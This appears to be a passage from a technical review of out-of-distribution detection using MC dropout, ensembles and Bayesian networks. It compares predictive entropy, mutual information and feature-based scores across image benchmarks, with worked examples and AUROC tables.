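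Disagreement does grow with distance from the data in some model classes. The standard example is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions for which exact inference is possible, with a kernel that makes nearby inputs have similar outputs:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2s²)

Before any data are observed, the variance is 1 everywhere. Observing the exact value at one point reduces the variance at distance d from it to 1 − exp(−d²/s²). This is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at distance s and 0.98 at distance 2s, so uncertainty is low only near the data. If the possible functions were instead all straight lines through the origin, one exact observation away from the origin would fix the slope and reduce the variance to zero everywhere.

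Common neural networks fall somewhere between these cases. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) studied Bayesian networks with infinitely wide layers, because these become Gaussian processes and allow exact inference. When they trained on two clusters of points, the uncertainty of a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged) followed the clusters much less closely than it did with the distance-based kernel. They attribute this to the ReLU network's uncertainty already varying from place to place before it has any data, and to its kernel, which does not appear to behave like a measure of distance. Networks of ordinary width showed much the same pattern under a slow but accurate sampling method, so poor approximation was not the cause.

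Replacing the ReLU units with cosine units made the uncertainty look almost like that of the distance-based kernel. Gal and Ghahramani had suggested cosine units in 2016 for cases where one expects a smooth function and wants uncertainty to increase far from the data. They also observed that MC dropout's uncertainty kept growing away from the data with ReLU units but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose outputs level off. They therefore treated disagreement on distant inputs as dependent on the network's design from the beginning.

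The prior over the weights matters too. D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two different priors, and both versions fitted the data well but differed enormously in their uncertainty elsewhere. They also tested images, using an infinitely wide ReLU network trained on pairs of digits. The most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture from FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images. Comparing these extremes shows that the two groups can overlap but gives little indication of how often they do.

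Making a model generalise better can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. On data with a repeating pattern, D'Angelo and Henning compared the distance-based kernel with a periodic kernel, which assumes the pattern repeats forever. The periodic kernel roughly halved the test error, from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty no longer indicated where the training data had been. If the pattern does continue, confidence far from the data is justified, but a detector that relies on uncertainty can't identify those inputs as unfamiliar.

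Bayesian methods may still succeed at OOD detection. Raina and Schmah found that Bayesian scores outperformed the corresponding scores from ordinary networks when the training set had 5,000 or fewer examples from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their new scores use the average logits of a Bayesian network rather than the predictive entropy of dropout passes.

Direct tests of dropout on this point have given conflicting results. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and used them to predict later values. At a point far beyond the data, the network with dropout off confidently predicted a value that made no sense. MC dropout also predicted badly, but the variation between its passes had increased, which at least gave a warning.

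Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found that the variance of dropout passes did not rise where training data were missing. They fitted a known curve after removing all the data from the middle of its range. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout variance stayed roughly constant. Changing the random starting weights didn't alter this. In a two-dimensional version with a circular hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole with no more variance than outside it. Combining the passes of several separately trained dropout networks did produce higher uncertainty in the gap, because the networks differed most from one another where data were missing.

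Network size may explain part of the conflict. The carbon dioxide networks had four or five layers of 1,024 units, while Djupskås and colleagues used two layers of 32 units for the curve and 124 for the hole. According to *Deep Insights*, larger models tend to be more uncertain away from the data because they can fit the same data in more ways. But nobody has shown that size is the cause, and Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method outright would require more experiments. Both studies also measured the variance of a predicted number, not the entropy of class probabilities.

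### From disagreement to a flat average

Predictive entropy is higher than expected entropy when the passes give different probabilities. This alone does not show that the score can detect unfamiliar inputs, because a detector works only if they get higher scores than familiar ones.

Disagreement between logits flattens the average only when it changes the probabilities, because the logits are converted to probabilities before averaging. Suppose the five curves from the start of this section had given logits of 40, 24, 16, 8 and 4. These are spread over a wider range than before, but they all strongly favour class 1, so the averaged probability is 0.996 and the entropy is only 0.02.

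Gal and Ghahramani looked at both logits and probabilities in their rotated-digit experiment. They trained LeNet, an early image network, on the MNIST digits, applying dropout only before the final layer, at a rate of 0.5. They then rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps to make 12 images and ran each through the network 100 times. The network labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7.

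For the upright digit, the logits for class 1 were well above those for every other class on all the passes. For the images in the middle of the sequence, the ranges of the leading classes overlapped, and the softmax outputs could vary from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Gal and Ghahramani argue that the network should ask a person to label such an image rather than just return "5", and they name entropy as one way to measure the uncertainty.

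The experiment shows that dropout can turn overlapping logits into widely varying probabilities, as the argument requires. But it used only one digit in 12 positions, and Gal and Ghahramani presented scatter plots without an error rate for a detector. They also did not compare the result with the softmax entropy of the same network with dropout off, which might have flagged the same images.

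## Does a high score mean an unfamiliar input or an ambiguous one?

An image halfway through Gal and Ghahramani's rotation could get a high entropy in two ways. The passes could each be confident but favour different digits, which is what the Bayesian argument predicts for an unfamiliar input. Or every pass could divide its probability between the same two digits, as a good classifier should when an input is familiar but ambiguous. Predictive entropy is high in both cases because it depends only on the average across passes, which is flat either way.

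### Splitting the entropy into two parts

Rearranging the definition of mutual information gives

predictive entropy = mutual information + expected entropy

In the usual interpretation, expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, because it is high when individual passes spread their probability over several classes. Mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, because it is high when the passes disagree. The table applies the formula to four invented inputs to a three-class classifier, with entropies in nats.

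| Input | Class probabilities | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | All passes (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | All passes (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Unfamiliar, passes disagree | Half (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), half (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Unfamiliar, passes agree | All passes (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

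A detector with a predictive entropy threshold of 0.5 would flag both the ambiguous input and the unfamiliar one on which the passes disagree. The two inputs have identical averaged probabilities, so no other score computed from the average, such as its top probability, could separate them. Mutual information separates them because it is 0 for the ambiguous input and 0.58 for the unfamiliar one.

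Smith and Gal describe mutual information as the amount someone would learn about the network's weights from the input's true label. For the input on which the passes disagree, we can treat each half of the passes as equally likely to be right before the label is known. If the label turns out to be the first class, the half that favoured it is right with probability 0.96/(0.96 + 0.02), or 98%. Averaged over the three possible labels, the uncertainty about which half is right falls from ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to 0.11, a difference of 0.58, as in the table. For the ambiguous input, every pass predicted the same probabilities, so the label gives no reason to prefer one pass over another.

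Some studies measure disagreement by the variance of the class probabilities across passes. Smith and Gal show that this variance, summed over the classes, is the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. This may explain why the variance works fairly well in practice. For the input with contradictory passes, the summed variance is 0.44.

Neither term in the formula can be negative, so mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, and an input with low predictive entropy must also have low mutual information. The last input in the table is low on both, so neither score detects it. Smith and Gal found that their own digit classifier made confident predictions on nonsense images.

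This limit applies to the value of mutual information, not to how it ranks inputs. Suppose an unfamiliar input has a predictive entropy of 0.30 and a mutual information of 0.10. It scores below the table's ambiguous input on predictive entropy but above it on mutual information. Switching to mutual information can therefore help even when an unfamiliar input has fairly low predictive entropy, if the passes disagree a little.

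### False alarms from ambiguous images

Smith and Gal showed the problem with a dropout network trained on MNIST. They gradually turned one digit into another in two ways. The first blended the images pixel by pixel, so the midpoint showed both digits superimposed. The second blended the images' codes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. These midpoints still resembled handwriting but could pass for either digit.

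Predictive entropy was high on both routes wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the autoencoder route but peaked clearly along the pixel route, where the images were unlike the training data. Smith and Gal repeated the comparison at the midpoints between 3,000 random pairs of test digits from different classes. Again, only mutual information distinguished the pixel midpoints from the autoencoder midpoints.

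A detector based on predictive entropy would therefore raise false alarms on ambiguous digits. This conclusion depends on the autoencoder's intermediate images resembling real handwriting. Because the experiment used only artificial images, it doesn't show how often such false alarms would occur in practice.

Smith and Gal suspected that earlier studies had overlooked the problem because their test sets contained too few ambiguous images. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) created many such images, each by blending the codes of two MNIST digits and decoding the result. They drew several labels for each image from the predictions of a group of networks. They then mixed these images with an equal number of ordinary digits to make a dataset called Dirty-MNIST, trained three different networks on it, and used FashionMNIST clothing as the OOD set.

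This experiment used the softmax entropy of a single ordinary network as the score, not predictive entropy from dropout. The AUROC was 0.83 or 0.84 for all three networks, and the entropies of the clothing images overlapped heavily with those of the ambiguous digits. Half of the in-distribution test images were ambiguous, so the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs against clean and ambiguous digits. If entropy separated the clothing perfectly from the clean digits, its AUROC against the ambiguous digits would be only about 0.67.

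Mukhoti and colleagues detected the clothing another way, by scoring each image on how densely the training images surrounded it in the network's internal features. This score reached an AUROC of 0.999 with the network they designed for this purpose, but only 0.71 and 0.89 with the other two.

Dropout might have improved the entropy score in this experiment if the passes had disagreed on the clothing images. But averaging would not have lowered the entropy of the ambiguous digits, because a network trained on them should spread its probability across classes on every pass. Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate this with an ensemble of five networks on a problem with one input variable. Predictive entropy was high where the training labels were mixed and where there were no training data, while mutual information was high only where there were no data.

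They also tested the two scores in active learning, where the score determines which images a person labels next. The pool contained 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Ambiguous images teach a classifier little, so a good score should rank them low. With an ensemble of three networks, mutual information and feature density both worked well on this pool. Predictive entropy did worse than feature density, and the gap widened as the training set grew. With only ordinary digits in the pool, the ensemble needed 155 labelled images to reach 90% accuracy using mutual information and 185 using predictive entropy.

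Ambiguity is common in some practical tasks, such as semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. For street scenes, *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* (2018) lists distant objects, underexposed areas and unclear category definitions as sources of aleatoric uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that predictive entropy is a reliable OOD measure only when no samples are ambiguous.

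That conclusion is too strict if "reliable" means better than chance, since softmax entropy still had an AUROC of about 0.84 when half the familiar images were ambiguous. Ambiguity does make the score worse, but it can do so by causing missed detections rather than extra false alarms. Suppose 10% of a detector's familiar inputs are ambiguous, with entropies around 0.8, and an engineer sets the threshold to flag 5% of held-out familiar inputs. The ambiguous inputs push the threshold up to about 0.8. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%, but the detector now misses every unfamiliar input with entropy below that threshold, including many it would have caught if the familiar inputs had all been clear.

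### Does mutual information detect unfamiliar inputs better?

Subtracting expected entropy from the score prevents false alarms from ambiguity, but it also discards any evidence in expected entropy that an input is unfamiliar. On an unfamiliar input, all the passes may give similar, spread-out probabilities. If every pass gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), predictive entropy is 1.09, almost the maximum for three classes, but mutual information is zero.

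Smith and Gal found signs of this in their digit network. They compressed MNIST images into codes of two numbers, decoded points across the resulting plane into images, and mapped the network's uncertainty. Between the clusters of digits, predictive entropy was high and mutual information low, as expected for ambiguous images. But the same combination appeared in large regions far from any training data, where mutual information would miss images that predictive entropy would flag.

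Whether predictive entropy or mutual information works better therefore depends on the familiar inputs as well as the unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that if nearly all the familiar inputs are clear, their expected entropy is low, so a high predictive entropy is good evidence of unfamiliarity whichever term it comes from. The standard image collections are mostly like this. They cite an earlier result from Malinin and Gales's *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), in which predictive entropy outperformed mutual information.

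#### Results with dropout and ensembles

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) compared the scores using dropout in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*. They trained 18-layer image networks separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet. They tested each network on images from the other three datasets and from a fifth that none had trained on, using ten dropout passes per image. Averaged over all pairs of training and test datasets, predictive entropy was one of the two best scores. The measures of epistemic uncertainty, including mutual information, did much worse.

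The exceptions were networks trained on Tiny ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, where the epistemic measures did best. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that the aleatoric measures performed well overall because the datasets contain little noise, which agrees with Mukhoti and colleagues' explanation. Using only ten passes may also have hurt mutual information, because it underestimates both scores by the same average amount, which is a larger fraction of mutual information.

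A related test used corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which many benchmarks would count as in-distribution. The epistemic measures were much better at detecting mild corruption, but this advantage disappeared as the corruption became stronger.

The difference between predictive entropy and mutual information is smaller with deep ensembles. Mukhoti and colleagues tested ensembles of five networks on five combinations of training and OOD sets. Predictive entropy had the higher AUROC in four of the five, and the gap was never more than 0.03. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, predictive entropy reached 0.977 and mutual information 0.972. Mutual information did better with ensembles of three networks trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-O, a difficult OOD set. Its AUROC was 0.02 to 0.04 higher for all three network designs, but neither score exceeded 0.65.

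#### Results with variational networks

Raina and Schmah compared the scores on variational Bayesian networks that do not use dropout, so their results are only indirect evidence about dropout. Each weight in these networks has its own Gaussian distribution, whose mean and width are fitted during training. For each image, Raina and Schmah drew 500 sets of weights and averaged the predictions.

The table gives the AUROC of five scores for networks trained on 5,000 images. The softmax entropy comes from a separate, ordinary network. The "maximum average logit" is the largest logit after averaging over the 500 draws, and a low value counts as suspicious. The "neighbour score" measures how far an image's average logits are from those of nearby training images, adjusted for images close to several classes. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, KMNIST contains Japanese characters,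 and Places365 contains photographs of scenes.

| Training set | OOD set | Softmax entropy | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Maximum average logit | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.793 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.982 | 0.979 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.717 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| MNIST | KMNIST | 0.840 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 0.825 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.944 |
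| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.790 | 0.930 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.827 | 0.834 | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 0.925 | 0.934 | 0.608 | 0.951 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.959 | 0.969 | 0.564 | 0.976 | 0.950 |

On MNIST, predictive entropy and mutual information perform almost equally well. On CIFAR-10, mutual information performs far worse, and against Textures it is close to chance. A predictive entropy threshold that catches 95% of the texture images would also flag 16% of the CIFAR-10 images, while a mutual information threshold that catches as many would flag 55%. The 45% of CIFAR-10 images that mutual information would not flag scored below nearly all the textures, but the other CIFAR-10 images mostly scored above them. The sampled networks therefore disagreed more on about half of the familiar photographs than on most of the unfamiliar textures.

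Raina and Schmah attribute the poor CIFAR-10 results to the prior. Their prior on each weight was a single Gaussian for CIFAR-10 and a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians for MNIST. The prior may well matter, but the experiments don't isolate its effect, because the CIFAR-10 network was also larger and started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, while the MNIST network started from scratch. Even with the mixture prior, the distribution they fitted to each MNIST weight was a single Gaussian.

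The close match on MNIST also depended on the size of the training set. With only 500 training images, mutual information did better against KMNIST (0.861 to 0.753), but predictive entropy did better against Omniglot (0.991 to 0.939).

Comparing predictive entropy with softmax entropy gives a rough idea of what the Bayesian network added. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over the four OOD sets rose only from 0.905 to 0.912, so an ordinary network run once did nearly as well as 500 sampled ones. On MNIST, the gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.28. The two MNIST networks had similar accuracy (97.9% and 97.0%), so a better classifier is unlikely to explain all of the gain. However, they were trained separately and by different methods, so some of the gain may come from training rather than averaging.

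The scores based on average logits were slightly better still. The maximum average logit had the highest AUROC against every CIFAR-10 OOD set, averaging 0.926, against 0.907 for an ordinary network's maximum logit. On MNIST, the maximum average logit and the neighbour score both averaged 0.964, against 0.956 for predictive entropy. The difference from an ordinary network was greatest with small training sets. With 1,000 MNIST training images, an ordinary network's maximum logit averaged 0.504, no better than guessing, while the maximum average logit averaged 0.935.

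Neither of these scores measures how much the sampled networks disagree, because averaging the logits removes that information. Raina and Schmah's best results therefore came from averaging over many networks and keeping the logit information that softmax discards, not from isolating epistemic uncertainty.

#### Where ambiguity is common

Mutual information should have its greatest advantage when many familiar inputs are ambiguous, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* reports that Smith and Gal's approach gave poor OOD detection on images with many ambiguous pixels.

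Mutual information did better than predictive entropy in Smith and Gal's test with photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network trained on ImageNet, added a dropout layer before a new final layer, and ran 20 passes per image. The task was to separate adversarial examples from ordinary test images and copies with random noise added. For an attack that changed the network's answer 90% of the time, predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.07 and mutual information 0.73. For an attack that succeeded 56% of the time, the figures were 0.43 and 0.56.

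An AUROC of 0.07 means the altered images nearly always had lower predictive entropy than the ordinary ones. Smith and Gal infer that many of the ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network. But they also note that an attack lowers entropy as a side effect of raising the probability of a wrong class. Ordinary unfamiliar photographs haven't been altered to do this, so the result probably exaggerates the advantage of mutual information for OOD detection.

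### Does the split really measure two kinds of uncertainty?

The formula is exact, but researchers dispute the interpretation of its two terms as "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues note that aleatoric uncertainty is undefined for an input that the training source never produces. For example, there is no true probability that a letter A is a 3 instead of an 8. The passes still have an expected entropy on that letter, which may help to detect it, but this entropy doesn't measure real ambiguity between digits.

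Expected entropy can also misestimate aleatoric uncertainty for familiar inputs. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value, an observation Schweighofer and colleagues credit to Wimmer and colleagues (2023). Suppose an image has two equally likely labels, so its true entropy is 0.69. If half the passes give (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), expected entropy is zero, and the formula counts all the uncertainty as epistemic. If the image is clear but a badly trained network gives (0.5, 0.5) on every pass, expected entropy is 0.69 and mutual information is zero, so the formula counts uncertainty caused by poor training as ambiguity in the image.

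Another objection is that mutual information uses the average prediction in place of the unknown true probabilities. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each pass's prediction from the average over all passes. Schweighofer and colleagues repeat an earlier criticism that this average may differ from the true probabilities even if the distribution over weights is exactly right.

One alternative to mutual information measures the divergence of every pass from every other pass. For the input with contradictory passes in the first table, it gives 1.82 nats, compared with 0.58 for mutual information. Unlike mutual information, it grows without bound as one pass's probability for a class approaches zero while another's does not. Adding this pairwise measure to expected entropy gives another measure of total uncertainty. In the dropout tests described above, that sum and predictive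 entropy were the two best OOD scores. The choice of definition therefore seems to matter less for detection than whether the score includes expected entropy.

Some engineers include examples of unfamiliar inputs in the training data, a technique called outlier exposure. According to *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, this shifts uncertainty from epistemic to aleatoric and makes predictive entropy more reliable, although it also raises the question of whether those inputs are still OOD. Suppose an engineer trains a digit classifier to give every digit a probability of 0.1 whenever the input is clothing. If the training succeeds, every pass gives a flat output on clothing, so predictive entropy is near its maximum, but mutual information is near zero and would miss the clothing.

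Mutual information is usually interpreted as measuring a lack of knowledge that more data can remove. The best support for this interpretation comes from changing the amount of training data. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained ensembles on all of CIFAR-10 instead of 10% of it, average mutual information on the test images fell from 0.46 to 0.05, while the average softmax entropy of a single network fell only from 0.32 to 0.27.

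However, the same pattern creates a problem for OOD detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful as ID data accumulate, because the distribution over weights narrows towards a single solution. Unfamiliar inputs can still occur, so even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not be enough to detect them. The two-hypothesis example from Henning and colleagues is an extreme case of this problem.

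Dropout with a fixed rate partly avoids this problem, given Osband and colleagues' proof about duplicated data. But for the same reason, mutual information computed from dropout passes need not fall with more evidence, so it is a doubtful measure of what the network has yet to learn.

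## How well does the score separate image datasets, and how do other detectors compare?

In most image tests of the score, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and compare its entropies on held-out images from that dataset with its entropies on images from another. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) ran an early test of this kind in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They proposed deep ensembles, which average the softmax outputs of several separately trained networks, and used MC dropout as the main method for comparison.

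### Digits against letters

They trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST digits, then gave it letters from notMNIST. The dropout version applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 after every hidden layer. For each image they computed predictive entropy from different numbers of dropout passes or separate networks, then plotted the scores as histograms.

Dropout and the ensemble both gave digits low scores. On the letters, the dropout histogram had a peak near zero, so for some letters the network put almost all the probability on a single digit. The ensemble's entropy on the letters also rose much faster with the number of networks than the dropout entropy did with the number of passes.

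The speed of that rise depends on how much the dropout passes disagree, because adding passes doesn't change expected entropy on average, and any increase in the average score comes from mutual information. A slow rise means that the passes mostly agreed about the letters. The low dropout rate probably contributed to this agreement, because each mask removed only about 20 of the 200 units in a layer, and all the passes shared one set of weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.5 and found that it performed worse, but they were comparing accuracy and probability estimates on ordinary digits, so a higher rate might still have produced better scores on letters.

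With a convolutional network trained on SVHN house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, MC dropout again gave overconfident predictions on the unfamiliar images, while the ensemble gave higher uncertainty.

The ensemble had a weakness too, in detecting letters that resemble digits. Its networks' predictions agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and less on letters that looked less like digits.

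Another test shows why the peak near zero matters. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mixed digits with letters, discarded every prediction whose averaged top probability fell below a threshold, and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every remaining letter as an error. With MC dropout, accuracy was low even at high thresholds, while the ensembles were much more robust. This test used the top probability instead of entropy, but entropy is low whenever the top probability is close to one. With ten classes, a top probability of 0.99 means the entropy is at most 0.08, so an entropy threshold would have accepted the same letters unless it also rejected nearly every digit.

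Some of the ensembles also trained on adversarial examples, but this doesn't explain the gap, because it raised the entropy on letters only slightly faster than ordinary ensemble training did. A bigger limitation is that the results are histograms and accuracy curves without an AUROC. They show a weakness in the score but not how often it ranks a letter above a digit.

### Corrupted images and excluded classes

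A milder test keeps the familiar classes but corrupts the images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared MC dropout, deep ensembles and several other methods on photographs with increasing blur, noise and other corruption. Every method's probabilities became less reliable as the corruption increased, but those from ensembles remained the most reliable overall. Dropout in the last layer alone gave less uncertainty on altered data than dropout throughout the network. Much of the comparison measured whether the probabilities matched the classifier's accuracy, and a method can do well on that without detecting corruption. For instance, a classifier that stays accurate on slightly blurred photographs should also stay confident on them.

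Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, treated corrupted images as OOD. They scored each image by entropy over 30 dropout passes. They trained one network on FashionMNIST clothing images, leaving out all three shoe classes, and two larger networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The OOD sets included the omitted shoes, blurred and badly cropped test images, textures and several kinds of noise.

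They reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of flags that are correct against the share of OOD inputs caught. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on the share of test images that are OOD. A useless score gets about 0.5 when half are OOD and about 0.1 when a tenth are, so these figures aren't comparable with AUROCs.

On the CIFAR networks, dropout entropy and the maximum softmax probability both scored above 0.83 for blurred and cropped images. On FashionMNIST, both failed on noise that looks nothing like clothing, with every pixel randomly set to one of two extreme values.

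Even so, dropout entropy did well overall. Sjögren and Trygg proposed a detector that fits a flat subspace to the network's features for the training images and measures how far a new image's features lie from it. Averaged over all their experiments, including some on text, dropout entropy came within 0.002 of that detector, and the maximum softmax probability was 0.060 behind it. Neither difference was statistically significant. They concluded that MC dropout performs well for OOD detection, and their main objections were the computation needed for the extra passes and the need to train with dropout.

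### From noise to similar photographs

Two preprints from 2026 report AUROCs for a range of OOD sets, and both label their results "MC dropout" although they use different scores. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, scored images by predictive entropy over ten passes with a dropout rate of 0.2. *Don't Collapse Your Features*, also by Ray, used mutual information over 20 passes with a rate of 0.5. Mitros (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Out of Distribution Detection*, reports AUROCs for entropy and mutual information in separate tables, so it is clear which score each result uses.

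The table lists the MC dropout results roughly from far-OOD to near-OOD. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 in the first four rows and on 100 classes of Tiny ImageNet in the last row.

| OOD set | Score from the passes | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Mutual information | 0.905 | *Don't Collapse Your Features* |
| SVHN house numbers | Mutual information | 0.875 | *Don't Collapse Your Features* |
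| 50 selected CIFAR-100 classes | Mutual information | 0.839 | *Don't Collapse Your Features* |
| All of CIFAR-100 | Predictive entropy | 0.842 | Ray and Srivastava |
| 100 other Tiny ImageNet classes | Predictive entropy | 0.551 | Ray and Srivastava |

Detection gets harder down the table, as expected, but it is imperfect even at the top. Noise images contain no objects, yet when a photograph is paired with a noise image, the photograph scores higher about one time in ten.

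The 50 CIFAR-100 classes, such as flowers, fruit and household items, have no direct counterpart in CIFAR-10. They exclude animals such as bears and foxes, which resemble CIFAR-10's dogs and cats. Ray and Srivastava used all 100 classes, which should be harder, but got almost the same AUROC. They also used a different network and score, so this doesn't show that the similar classes are easy to detect. Their AUROC of 0.842 is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.010. It is close to the 0.834 that Raina and Schmah obtained on the same pair of datasets with another kind of Bayesian network.

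When Ray and Srivastava swapped the two datasets, training on CIFAR-100 and testing on CIFAR-10, the best of the ten established methods, which included MC dropout, reached an AUROC of only 0.724. One likely reason is that CIFAR-100 is harder to classify. None of the ten methods classified more than 63% of its test images correctly. If a network's predictions are often uncertain for familiar images, those images also get high entropies and are harder to tell apart from unfamiliar ones.

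The Tiny ImageNet result is close to chance, and the same problem probably contributes to it. The most accurate classifier was right only 42.5% of the time. The best two alternatives did little better than dropout entropy, with AUROCs of 0.560 and 0.571. The classifier also received 512 features per image rather than the image itself, and the networks that computed those features had already been trained on Tiny ImageNet. If they had trained on all 200 classes, the half treated as unfamiliar was not new to them. The result is evidence that this task is hard, but only weak evidence about how dropout entropy handles unfamiliar photographs.

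### Scores based on logits and features

Several competing detectors need only one run of an ordinary network. The energy score uses the logits z₁ to z_K directly:

E = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

A high energy counts as a sign of an OOD input. Unlike entropy, energy depends on the overall level of the logits. For example, softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of 2, 1 and 0 as for logits of 12, 11 and 10, but the first set has an energy of −2.41 and the second has an energy of −12.41. Energy can therefore flag an input on which every logit is low, even if one class has a much higher logit than the others.

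Two other detectors use the network's features, the values that its last layer turns into logits. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th closest training image. The Mahalanobis score instead measures the distance to the average features of each class and takes the smallest. For features f and a class average μ, the squared distance is

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

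where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes. Dividing by the covariance adjusts for how much the features normally vary in each direction. For example, a deviation of 2 contributes 1 to d² along a direction with a standard deviation of 2, but 16 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5.

#### One comparison that used predictive entropy

This table gives Ray and Srivastava's results for detectors trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100.

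| Detector | Classifier accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic classifier | 87.1% | 0.861 |
| Mahalanobis | 86.5% | 0.856 |
| MC dropout, predictive entropy | 87.2% | 0.842 |
| VOLTA | 87.7% | 0.802 |
| Energy | 86.8% | 0.802 |
| SWAG | 88.4% | 0.798 |
| Temperature-scaled network | 87.0% | 0.777 |

The hyperbolic classifier compares features, in a curved space, with a prototype for each class and treats a small gap between its top two logits as a sign that the input is out-of-distribution. SWAG collects weights from the last stage of training, fits a Gaussian distribution to them, and averages the predictions of ten networks drawn from it. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant chosen to make the probabilities more reliable.

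MC dropout came third of the ten detectors in the full comparison. Its AUROC was 0.014 below the Mahalanobis score's, but that gap is too small to be convincing with three training runs each and standard deviations of about 0.01. Its lead of 0.040 over energy is more substantial. SWAG also averaged ten predictions and had a more accurate classifier, but its AUROC was lower than MC dropout's, so averaging over networks doesn't guarantee a good detector.

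VOLTA, the method that Ray and Srivastava propose, used features from a larger network pretrained on ImageNet, while the other methods trained a small network from scratch. Despite this advantage, its AUROC was lower than that of MC dropout. Ray and Srivastava also tested a version of VOLTA with dropout on at test time, and turning dropout off lowered its AUROC only from 0.833 to 0.831. That test used the top softmax probability as the score, so it doesn't measure what dropout adds to predictive entropy.

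The preprint's results call for some caution because the calibration error for MC dropout's probabilities is above 0.04 in the text but 0.0185 in the table. The comparison also leaves out deep ensembles, the strongest competing method in the earlier tests.

#### A comparison with ensembles and nearest neighbours

*Don't Collapse Your Features* does include an ensemble of five networks. The table gives the paper's AUROCs for detectors trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the same OOD sets as before.

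| Detector | Classifier accuracy | Noise | SVHN | CIFAR-100 subset | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.1% | 0.914 | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.867 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 93.0% | 0.905 | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.873 |
| Deep ensemble, variance | 95.3% | 0.893 | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.883 |
| Energy | 87.1% | 0.948 | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.880 |
| Nearest neighbour | 87.1% | 0.991 | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.897 |
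| Mahalanobis | 87.1% | 0.856 | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.679 |
| GOEN | 93.1% | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.908 | 0.948 |

The ensemble clearly beat MC dropout on the CIFAR-100 subset, where unfamiliar images most resemble familiar ones, but the two were almost tied on SVHN. The ordinary network's top probability beat both on noise. This may be because the variance and mutual information scores measure only disagreement, so they miss a noise image if every network or pass gives it similar, spread-out probabilities.

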